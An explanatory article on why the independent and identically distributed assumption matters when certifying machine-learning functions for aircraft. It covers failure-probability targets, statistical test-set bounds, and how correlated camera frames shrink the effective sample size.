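# The independent and identically distributed assumption in certifying machine-learning models for aircraft

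## What does certifying a learned aircraft function involve, and where does the assumption enter?

Most statistics on test data assume that the samples are independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that they neither influence nor predict one another and all come from one fixed probability distribution. Engineers who want to put a machine-learning model into an aircraft rely on this assumption when they use test results to predict how the model will perform in service. For example, if the model missed the runway in 10 of 10,000 test images, they predict that it will miss the runway in about one image in a thousand in service. This prediction is justified only if the test images are a random sample of the images that the camera will capture over years of flying, and in aviation there are good reasons to doubt that they are.

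Certification is the process in which an aviation authority examines an aircraft design and finds that it meets the safety rules. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains that authorities certify computer systems only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, and the same would apply to a learned function. Few precedents exist for certifying one. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported that commercial aircraft did not yet carry AI components, even for entertainment, so much of the discussion concerns prototypes and case studies.

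### Failure conditions and their probability targets

The safety work starts with the aircraft and reaches the software later. Engineers ask what would happen if each aircraft function stopped working or worked incorrectly. They use the answers to identify failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft that result from failures and affect its safety. They assign each condition a severity class, and each class has a limit on probability. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for large transport airplanes, gives these limits as averages per flight hour.

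| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too burdened to be reliable, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
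| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | about 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

Engineers call such a limit a quantitative safety objective. For minor failure conditions, the FAA does not require a calculation showing that the design meets it.

The class depends on the effect of a failure, regardless of the technology. Luettig and colleagues analyze a small learned classifier that identifies which light-emitting diode (LED) is plugged into an aircraft computer, using only the LED's current and voltage. Getting the color wrong has no safety effect. If the classifier reports a working LED as broken, mechanics replace it early, which is minor. Reporting a broken LED as working is major, since the LED stays dark while the system treats it as lit. If the classifier mistakes another device for an LED, the computer may drive current into that device and start a fire, which is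 catastrophic. The failure-probability targets for a single model can therefore range from none to one in a billion.

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the 1960s, when the British authority was preparing to certify Concorde. It put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left one per ten million hours for all systems together. The authority assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, giving one per billion flight hours for each. The FAA has kept the number because the safety record under it has been acceptable, but it treats the number as an aid to judgment. Meeting it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen, and no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure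 is.

Two accounting rules bear on learned functions in particular. A runway detector works for a few minutes of each flight, and the FAA does not let an applicant dilute the risk of those minutes over hours of cruise; for a failure condition tied to one phase, the limit applies per flight. Nor can the applicant usually discount a failure because bad weather is rare. Where the airplane's designers intend it to fly in cloud or land in very low visibility, the safety analysis should normally give that condition a probability of 1. (For some other conditions the FAA publishes accepted probabilities, and applicants may propose their own if they have sound data.)

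### Why conventional software has an assurance level and no failure rate

Hardware such as pumps and circuits wears out or breaks at random, and engineers can estimate the failure rates from service records. They then use a fault tree, a diagram of which combinations of failures lead to which failure condition, to calculate the probability of each condition from the failure rates of the parts.

Software fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code, not because it wears out, and it will fail again whenever the same circumstances return. Exhaustive testing can expose such mistakes in a simple system, but the FAA accepts that for a complex one it may be impossible, because nobody can list all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Applicants may then use development assurance, which is planned, documented work to find and correct errors. The development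 assurance level (DAL) sets how rigorous that work must be, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety.

The standard for this work is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in 2011. The FAA describes the standard's guidance as objectives, activities that satisfy them, and evidence that they have been satisfied. Rushby counted 66 objectives in the previous edition, DO-178B. All of them applied at level A, 65 at level B, 57 at level C and 28 at level D. Rushby's *Explaining Certification* gives a total of 71 for the current edition.

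Certification relies heavily on traceability. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each line of code back to a requirement that justifies it. At level A, they also write tests from the requirements and measure how thoroughly those tests exercise the branches of the code. A branch that no test reaches may mean that the requirements lack detail or that the code contains something nobody asked for.

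None of this yields a failure probability. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, notes that the standards deliberately avoid the notion and that engineers have allocated quantitative safety objectives only to hardware. Yet the regulations tie the severity of a failure to its permitted rate, and Rushby asks why more evidence of correctness should support a claim of rarer failure. Building on earlier work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, he calls software perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. An assessor may reasonably think level A software more likely to be perfect than level B software, and since perfect software never fails, the chance of failure cannot exceed the chance of imperfection. This explains why more evidence of correctness supports a claim of rarer failure, but not how anyone would justify the particular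 figure of one in a billion.

The standard also has some room for numerical evidence. The contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) includes exhaustive input testing, software reliability models and service history under the heading of alternative methods, though these are secondary for conventional software.

### What changes when behavior comes from examples

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. In supervised learning, developers collect examples paired with the right answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match those answers well. Most work on aircraft deals with models that finish training before they enter service, so their weights stay fixed in flight. Even so, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues observe in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), data determine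 how such a model behaves, rather than instructions as in an ordinary program.

Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, point out that no text could define every way a runway may look through a given camera in every kind of weather and light. Developers of a runway detector therefore collect images, possibly millions of them, and assume that the images will cover what the written requirement leaves out. Traceability is lost because a trained network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and no weight in it corresponds to a requirement such as "find the runway in rain". A reviewer can still confirm that the onboard code computes the network correctly, but this does not show that the network finds runways.

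Developers run the model on data for which they know the right answers and count the errors. This count now provides much of the evidence that requirements and traceability used to provide. Pai expects authorities to want a quantitative safety objective, in addition to a DAL, for the machine-learnt component, meaning the trained model and the processing before and after it. American and European guidance on this is still in development.

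The count means little if the same samples were used to build the model, so developers divide their data into three parts. The algorithm uses the training set to adjust the weights. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and choose settings such as its size, alternating between training and comparison until they are satisfied. (Aviation engineers use "validation" to mean checking that requirements are correct and complete, which causes some confusion.) Developers don't use the test set until the model is final. If they use it earlier to pick the version that scores best, the score overstates the model's performance, because they have partly selected for luck on those particular samples.

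### The operational design domain and the operational distribution

Two descriptions of the intended use help to decide where test data should come from. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which the model is meant to work, for example, paved runways of a certain width, approaches between three and four degrees, day and night, and visibility above one kilometer. The operational distribution is how often each kind of input occurs in service, such as the share of approaches that take place at night, in haze, or at an airport with faded markings.

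Two airlines can fly the same aircraft within the same operational design domain (ODD) and have very different operational distributions, if one serves desert airports and the other serves the coast of Norway. Pai sensibly wants developers to characterize how often different conditions occur as part of defining the ODD, but a list of limits does not provide those frequencies. Someone has to measure or estimate them, and they cannot be measured directly for an aircraft that has not yet entered service.

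### How a deterministic model can have a failure probability

A model with fixed weights is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same output, right or wrong. It may therefore seem odd to speak of the model's probability of failure.

Think of a printed dictionary with a few misprints. Nothing about the book is random, yet a reader has a definite chance of hitting a misprint on the next look-up, and that chance depends on which words the reader tends to look up. Pai defines the failure probability of a model in the same way:

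P(failure) = Σ e(x) · P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the probability that input x arrives, and e(x) is 1 if the model's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The only randomness is in which input the camera receives. For a model that chooses between two answers, such as "sign" and "no sign", Pai shows that the sum equals the generalization error, which is the model's expected error on new inputs from a given distribution, when every wrong answer counts as one error.

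A model therefore has a failure probability only for a given distribution of inputs. For example, a hypothetical detector might miss the runway in 1 of 1,000 images in clear air and 50 of 1,000 in fog. An airline that meets fog in 2% of its images would get about 2 misses per 1,000, while one that meets fog in 20% would get about 11, with the same model and the same ODD. If an authority assessed the detector under the rule that a condition the airplane is meant to handle has a probability of 1, the relevant rate would arguably be the 50 misses per 1,000 in fog.

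### "Independent" and "identically distributed"

The two halves of the assumption are separate conditions, and either can fail alone.

Samples are independent if knowing some of them doesn't change the probabilities for the others. If A is an event in one sample and B is an event in another, the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities, P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B). Samples are identically distributed if each is drawn from the same probability distribution.

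Suppose a pollster wants to know how many people in a town own a bicycle. If she draws names at random from the town register, her answers are, for practical purposes, iid. If she picks households at random and questions everyone at home, the answers are not independent, because members of a family tend to have similar cycling habits, so one answer helps predict the next. If she draws names at random but takes half of them from a village in the hills, the answers are independent but not identically distributed.

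The runway detector is tested on video from a camera in the aircraft's nose. Neighboring frames show almost the same scene, so they are not independent. If low sun hides the runway in one frame, it probably hides it in the next, so a thousand frames of one approach can't be counted as a thousand separate trials. Developers could avoid this problem by taking one frame from each of a thousand approaches. But if those approaches were all flown in summer at five airports, and the aircraft then enters service in winter at fifty, the test frames may be iid and still come from the wrong distribution. Certification therefore needs a stronger assumption than textbooks usually state, namely that the test samples are drawn independently from the operational distribution.

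In Pai's own case study, the assumption enters early, when he sets the requirement for the model. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for No Entry signs, and the system warns the crew when it finds one. The pilots are looking out too, so a failure is only minor. From the safety assessment, Pai derives a limit for the machine-learnt component: it may fail to confirm a sign in no more than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The component examines 12 images in a row and confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least 6. To work out how often the model may miss the sign in a single image, Pai treats the 12 results as iid and uses the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. He finds that the model may miss the sign in up to about 12% of images, and sets the requirement at 10%. At that rate, the model would miss the sign in seven or more of the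 12 images about 5 times in 100,000, well within the limit.

But the images form a time series from one camera, and Pai concedes that they are identically distributed but not independent. In the extreme case, where all 12 look alike to the model, if it misses one it misses them all. The component then fails at one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit, even though the model meets its requirement exactly. Pai responds that he uses the assumption only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify the finished component against them on data that are not iid. That is a fair defense, but it means that the 10% figure for single images is weak evidence of how reliable the component is, and that developers must rely on tests of whole sequences. Developers can only estimate the 10% from a test set, and the usual formulas for how many images they need also assume independence.

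## What does a test set prove if the assumption holds?

Even if developers draw every test image independently from the operational distribution and use none of them to build the model, the measured error rate is only an estimate, because another draw of images would have produced a somewhat different rate. A few formulas describe how far off the estimate may be, and the simplest covers a model that passes every test.

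### Tests without a failure

A model with an unknown failure probability p passes one test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails on 1% of inputs has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 such tests. If a model passes all 300, an assessor can therefore rule out failure probabilities above 1%, with a 5% risk of accepting a model that fails that often.

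In general, the assessor chooses an acceptable risk α and looks for the failure probability at which a clean run has exactly that chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α gives

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

and the assessor can state, with confidence 1 − α, that the true failure probability is below this value. At 95% confidence the value is almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is about 3. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives the general approximation ln(1/α)/n.

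To show a failure rate below one in a thousand, developers need about 3,000 tests without a failure. Pai's limit for the taxiing camera, 2 failures in 10,000 operations, would require about 15,000 operations without a failure. A limit of one in a billion would require about 3 billion.

The 95% describes the test procedure. A model worse than the limit would pass at most one test campaign in 20. This does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% probability of meeting the limit. To calculate that probability, the assessor would also have to specify how plausible good and bad models were before the test.

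### Tests with some failures

Most models make some mistakes. If the model fails k of n tests, the assessor uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of seeing k or fewer failures at a true failure probability p:

P(k or fewer) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0 to k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n tests fail. The upper limit is the largest p for which this probability is at least α. The lower limit is the smallest p for which the probability of seeing at least the observed number of failures is at least α. Using α/2 instead of α for each limit gives the exact binomial interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval. For a detector that misses the runway in 10 of 10,000 images, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 misses per thousand images.

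A test set with failures can still support a claim, but it has to be larger. To show a failure rate below one in a thousand, a developer needs about 3,000 tests with no failures, 4,700 with one or 6,300 with two. The developer has to choose one of these plans before testing. Running 3,000 tests, seeing one failure and then extending the run to 4,700 gives a bad model two chances to pass, which raises the risk of passing it from 5% to between 7% and 8%.

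Langford also warns against the common shortcut of treating the error rate as if it followed a bell curve and reporting the average plus or minus two standard deviations. When the model makes no errors, the standard deviation is zero, so the interval has zero width, which implies that the model is perfect no matter how few examples were tested. This makes the formula a poor fit for safety work, where everyone hopes for tests without errors.

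### Hoeffding's inequality and its price

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an observed average is far from the true one:

P(|observed rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

It applies to any independent measurements between 0 and 1, so developers can also use it for scores that are not simply right or wrong.

To prove the bound, let Xᵢ be 1 if test i fails and 0 if it passes, and let λ be a positive number. The observed rate falls short of p by ε or more exactly when the product of the n terms exp(λ(p − Xᵢ)) is at least exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most the expected value of the product divided by exp(λnε). Because the tests are independent, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values. Each of these is at most exp(λ²/8), so setting λ = 4ε bounds the chance by exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for the chance that the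 observed rate exceeds p by ε or more, and adding the two gives the factor 2.

The inequality is convenient but requires a very large test set when failures are rare. The table compares it with the failure-free bound at 95% confidence. For this comparison, ε equals the limit and only errors in the dangerous direction count, which removes the factor 2.

| Limit on failures per test | Clean tests needed, failure-free bound | Samples needed, Hoeffding's inequality |
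|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

At 99% confidence, the last row becomes 4.6 billion clean tests for the exact binomial calculation and 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples for Hoeffding's inequality (2.6 × 10¹⁸ with the factor 2). The ratio is 1/(2ε), or half a billion. Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples because it has to hold even for a failure rate near one half, where failure counts vary most. Counts vary much less when the failure rate is near zero, and the exact calculation accounts for this. At high error rates the difference is small. For 38 errors in 100 tests, Langford gets a 90% interval of 26% to 50% from the inequality and 30% to 47% from the exact calculation.

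### Where the two halves of the assumption enter

Both derivations rely on independence when they multiply probabilities or expected values. Suppose 3,000 frames come from one approach and are so similar that the model either passes on all of them or fails on all of them. The chance of a run with no failures is then 1 − p, not (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, and such a run provides no more evidence than a single passed test. Real frames fall between this extreme and full independence, and their effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would provide as much information.

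If the tests are independent but have different failure probabilities, the failure-free bound and Hoeffding's inequality still hold for the average failure probability over the test conditions. The failure-free bound holds because a run without failures is never more likely than it would be if every test had the average failure probability. This follows from the rule that a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean.

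That average can differ from the failure probability in service. If developers test the detector from the earlier example, which misses more often in fog, only in clear air, they can correctly establish a rate close to 1 miss in 1,000, but the airline that often meets fog will get about 11 in 1,000. Testing on more clear-air images would make the developers' estimate more precise without bringing it closer to that airline's rate. Langford calls independent draws from the distribution of interest the only unverifiable assumption in this theory, and all of the theory's results depend on it.

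### A 2026 proposal to certify one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose extending aviation's numerical targets to AI regulation in general. An authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of input disturbances that the model must tolerate. The developer would then compute an upper bound on the failure rate, and the model would pass if the bound did not exceed the limit. Their example is a car's automatic emergency brake with a limit of 10⁻⁹. They write that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate in advance the sample size needed for 99% confidence, but they don't calculate it. The inequality requires the 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples found above, which would take about 73,000 years to check at a million images per second.

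A defender of the method could reply that it estimates a probability of failure for each image instead of counting failures one by one. A tool called RoMA creates many slightly disturbed copies of an image and records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each copy. It fits a normal distribution to these values, after transforming them if necessary, and calculates the probability that a disturbance would push the confidence past a threshold. A second tool, gRoMA, averages these probabilities over many images and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average. If the probabilities for all images lay within a very narrow range, Hoeffding's inequality would require far fewer samples, because the number required is proportional to the square of the range.

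But the developer would have to know that range, and the published demonstration only estimates it. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, tested an image classifier on 100 images per category with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. For scores that can range from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a bound of 2 · exp(−0.5), or about 1.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. They reported error risks below 0.2% because they set the range to five standard deviations either side of the mean, assuming the scores were normally distributed. Even if one accepts this assumption, a tolerance of 5 percentage points is 50 million times larger than one in a billion.

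For individual images, the assumption of a normal distribution is also hard to check at very small probabilities. An event with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the mean, but a sample of ten thousand disturbed copies of an image rarely includes a value more than four standard deviations out. A goodness-of-fit test on that sample therefore can't confirm that the distribution is still normal at six. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of exact results on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. This is good evidence for claims about probabilities of around 1%, but not for claims of one in a billion.

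The method measures how often small disturbances cause errors on images that the model otherwise classifies correctly, not how often the model fails in service. The classifier in the gRoMA experiment had an accuracy of 93.7%, so it misclassified roughly 6% of ordinary images without any disturbance. The robustness score of 99.91% for airplanes leaves such errors out. Levy and Perl also compare their limit, which is set per operating hour, with a probability per disturbed image. A camera that takes ten images per second takes 36,000 per hour, so the two can differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

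Levy and Perl concede that Hoeffding's bounds are very conservative, that the guarantee depends on normality, and that it no longer holds if conditions move outside the tested range. They present the braking case as a proof of concept and report no measurements for it. They sensibly suggest that an authority should set the limit publicly before anyone runs the test. The arithmetic would be manageable for a limit of one in a thousand, but not for one in a billion.

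### Bounds from the training data

Test images are expensive, and the model can't learn from images set aside for testing. Theorists have therefore looked for ways to bound the error on new inputs using the training data alone. But the training algorithm chose the model because it does well on those data, so a guarantee has to cover every model the algorithm might have chosen.

If there are M possible models, fixed before anyone sees the data, the basic result is

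true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/α)) / 2n)

This is Hoeffding's inequality with an extra term, ln M, to account for choosing the model from M candidates. The term is small for a thousand candidates but huge for a neural network. A network with 4.2 million weights of 32 bits each has 2 to the power of 134 million possible settings. With 60,000 training images, the square root comes to about 28, so the theory guarantees only that the error rate is no more than about 2,800%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

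More refined theories replace the count of models with other measures of complexity, but the resulting bounds for large networks are often still vacuous. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) gives a well-known reason to doubt such measures, which is that networks that do well on real data can also fit randomly assigned labels perfectly. A network can therefore get a perfect training score without learning anything that applies to new data, and a bound based only on that score and the network's size has to allow for this.

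*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) tests a network of 4.2 million weights that reads handwritten digits. The network was wrong on 0.82% of 10,000 held-out images. A classical PAC-Bayes bound on its error rate, which grows with how far training moves the model from a starting distribution chosen beforehand, was 947%, and the new bound was 8.8%. The new bound is much tighter, but an exact binomial calculation from the 82 errors on the held-out images gives an upper limit of just under 1% at 95% confidence, so a test set is still much the better tool when developers can obtain one.

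Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, wanted to use bounds on a model's error, derived from training data, in the hazard analysis of safety-critical systems. They acknowledged that traditional bounds fail for deep networks and that newer ones were still off by orders of magnitude, though already useful for ranking candidate models. Tighter bounds would still require the iid assumption, since the theory assumes the training data are drawn independently from the distribution in which the model will work.

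### How a test set wears out

The test-set formulas need no complexity term because the developers commit to one model before they see its results on the test images. If they use those images to choose among versions, the formulas must include one.

Suppose developers build 100 versions of a detector, all of which fail slightly more than once in a thousand images. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests by luck, so on average about five will pass, and the developers can present one of those with a perfect record. If they had listed all 100 versions beforehand, they could correct for this by dividing α by 100. Each version would then have to pass about 7,600 tests without a failure instead of 3,000, which is a manageable increase.

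Developers rarely work from a fixed list of models. They look at the failures, collect more images like them, retrain and test again. Each new version depends on the previous results, so the correction would have to cover every version they might have built if the results had been different, and the number of possible versions multiplies with each round. After enough rounds, the test set has in effect become training data. Developers who fix a model after a failed test therefore need new test images before they can use the simple formulas again.

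Information can also leak in less obvious ways, such as when developers rescale inputs to a common range. *Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), which came from work with Airbus on predicting structural failure from flight loads, discusses this routine step. Developers should calculate the minimum, maximum or average from the training set alone, then apply the same values to the test set. If they calculate them from all the data, the model has already received some information about the test samples.

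*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), written at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, proposes a separate certification data set. This set should at least come from different flights than the development data, and ideally an independent party would collect it. The paper illustrates the framework with a model that detects other aircraft, tested on 379 images, and states that this model is not meant for certification. Even if the model had made no errors and the images had been independent, 379 tests could only have shown a failure probability below about 0.8%.

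### The 1993 arguments against proving extreme reliability by testing

Before anyone proposed neural networks for airliners, two pairs of researchers asked whether testing could show that ordinary software fails less than once in a billion hours. Both concluded that it could not, for reasons that did not depend on flaws in the test data.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) assumes that chance enters only through a program's inputs, much as Pai later assumed for a trained model, and that every input has the same small probability of causing a failure. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission means an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. One test system would run for over a million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 systems running in parallel would take 114 years. For a program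 that reads ten inputs per second, the permitted failure probability per input is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Butler and Finelli then considered two ways around the problem. The first was to extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

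The other idea was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. For very reliable versions, feasible testing can't establish whether failures are independent, because joint failures could be a thousand times more frequent than independence predicts and still not appear in a century of testing.

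Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the question through degrees of belief. They explicitly set aside any doubt about whether the tests represent operation. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one half. To have the same chance of a billion hours without a failure, an observer must first see a billion hours without one.

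A stronger prior belief shortens the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which an observer wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test starts. That belief needs its own evidence, and a good record of the development method supplies little. If all n past projects using the method succeeded, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten. Conservative Bayesian inference, a later method, starts instead from the few prior beliefs that an assessor can justify.

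They did not think the target itself was absurd. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. The fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time, so accumulating the 3 billion failure-free hours that the bound requires would take about 30 such fleets flying for the full 30 years.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on the 1993 paper and wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. They rejected some readers' interpretation that the paper set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They also objected to people citing its argument to defend certifying software without any probability claim. In their view, if the calculation leaves little confidence in a system, that is useful to know before the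 system enters service.

They did accept that cheap computing had made large-scale testing more practical. Engineers can now run enormous numbers of simulated tests, and a fast network could process 3 billion images in a reasonable time. The remaining doubt is about the test equipment and the oracle, which is whatever decides if an output is correct. For an image model, the oracle is often a person who labels the pictures. If labelers make one mistake in 10,000, the wrong labels will outnumber the failures of a one-in-a-billion model by 100,000 to one, and somebody has to examine each apparent failure to find out whether the model or the label was wrong. If a label repeats the model's own mistake, the test will not detect the failure.

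## Why are samples from flight not independent, and what does that cost?

A camera that records 30 frames per second collects 100,000 frames in less than an hour. If those frames were independent and the model passed on all of them, the failure-free bound would put its failure rate below 3 in 100,000. But an hour of flying may include only a few approaches, perhaps all to one airport on one afternoon. The frames have so much in common that most add very little new information.

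### From neighboring frames to a whole fleet

Neighboring frames are the most obvious case. *Pack and Detect* (2018) reports that in 555 clips of ordinary video, totaling 176,126 frames, the areas that contain objects overlap by 94.4% on average from one frame to the next. A runway several kilometers ahead of a steadily descending aircraft probably changes even less between frames.

Developers can remove near-duplicates by keeping, say, one frame in fifty, but the remaining frames of an approach still show the same runway in the same sunlight and haze. A condition that causes model errors early in the approach may well cause them later.

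Separate approaches to one airport share the same markings, lights, terrain and buildings. If a detector mistakes a road beside the runway for the runway itself, it can repeat the mistake on every approach. Weather links airports, since one snowfall can cover the markings across a region for days. A slightly crooked camera or a scratched camera cover causes the same flaw in every image from that aircraft, wherever it flies.

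Samples may not be independent even when each flight contributes only one number. Airlines routinely reduce each flight's recordings to single values, such as touchdown speed or the highest rate of descent during the approach, and then analyze thousands of flights together. Höhndorf, Czado and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical modeling of dependence structures of operational flight data measurements*, point out that analysts often assume such values are iid without checking. They describe a statistical test for this assumption and ways to adjust data that fail it.

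The largest group of dependent samples is the fleet. Every aircraft in it carries the same model weights, and Pai notes that a trained model with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. Two pumps of the same design, by contrast, wear out at different times, so their failures are spread over the years. If an airport installs a sign that the model can't read, every aircraft that taxis past will miss it, even one carrying two copies of the model, until someone replaces the sign or the model. A thousand aircraft flying similar routes therefore provide much less than a thousand times the evidence of one.

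### Why failures come in bursts

Similar images don't have to produce similar errors. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, considers what a large error on one frame implies about the next. The error may be an isolated glitch that changing a single pixel would remove. The next frame differs by far more than a pixel, so the model is no more likely than usual to fail on it. But the aircraft may have entered conditions where training data was scarce or the task is harder. The next frame then comes from the same conditions, and the model makes a sequence of large errors.

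This matters because aircraft systems rarely act on one frame. They usually pass the model's outputs to a filter, which combines successive measurements into a steadier estimate. Common filters, such as the Kalman filter, assume uncorrelated errors. They can smooth out isolated glitches, but they treat a long run of errors in the same direction as a real measurement. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to check average errors separately for different parts of the input space, since a good overall average can hide a region where the model performs poorly.

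In *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, Bishop (1993) found the same pattern in conventional software. He examined two experimental programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor and mapped which inputs triggered each known fault. Each of the 30 faults occupied a connected region of the input space, often an angular or elongated one. When he drew each input at random from the full range, the chance of failure stayed constant. But when the inputs changed in small random steps, as temperatures and pressures do in a real plant, the programs failed in bursts, and the chance of a new failure fell the longer a program had run without one.

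In one simulation, a program's faulty region filled 10% of the input space, and each step from one input to the next was at most 3% of the range. With independent inputs, the program would run for nine cycles between failures on average. With small steps, it ran for over 100 more cycles on average after leaving the faulty region. Once it had survived 100 cycles, it would run for more than 1,000 further cycles on average, and after a very long survival, more than 5,000. An assessor who saw 5,000 cycles without failure and treated them as independent would conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability was below 0.06%, when it was actually about 10%.

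Bishop concluded that restarting a failed program does little good while the inputs stay similar, so an outage can last much longer than one would expect from the average failure rate. He also concluded that aircraft software may work for hours in straight and level flight, then fail during an aborted landing, when the inputs change quickly and are more likely to cross into a faulty region. He suggested that testers could find faults more easily by changing the inputs in larger steps than would occur in service, as long as the steps are not so large that they jump over the faulty regions.

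His programs were simple, and programmers had found many of the faults during development, so the faults may have been larger than those that survive into service. Some also came from misplaced boundaries in the code, which a neural network does not have. Still, sparse training data gives a good reason to expect connected regions of failure in a network too.

The same detector can make independent errors in one condition and nearly identical errors in another, depending on what causes them. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), a study of perception in automated cars, treats errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame because the drops keep changing. But if the surface of an oncoming car reflects light in a way that confuses the detector, the problem continues in every frame that shows the car.

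### What correlated samples are worth

Suppose a test set of n samples consists of equal groups of m, such as the frames of one approach, and that the results of any two samples in a group have correlation ρ. Different groups are independent. The effective sample size is then

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which determines how precisely the test measures the error rate. If each result has variance σ², the average of n independent results has variance σ²/n. When results come in groups of m, each result also has covariance ρσ² with each of the other m − 1 results in its group. These covariances raise the variance of the average to σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/n, the same as for a smaller sample of n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent results.

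The formula gives n when ρ = 0 and the number of groups when ρ = 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 has a large effect when errors are rare. For example, if a model that misses the runway in 1 of 1,000 frames misses it in one frame of an approach, it has about a 10% chance of missing it in any other frame of that approach, which is 100 times the usual rate.

For 100 approaches of 1,000 frames each, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.1, or 100.9, so the 100,000 frames are equivalent to about 990 independent ones. The table shows the effect of collecting more frames per approach or more approaches at the same correlation.

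| Approaches | Frames per approach | Total frames | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 917 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 991 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 9,174 |

If frames from the same approach have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size from 100 approaches cannot exceed 100/0.1, or 1,000, however many frames the camera records. One frame from each of 1,000 approaches gives a slightly larger effective sample size than a million frames from 100 approaches.

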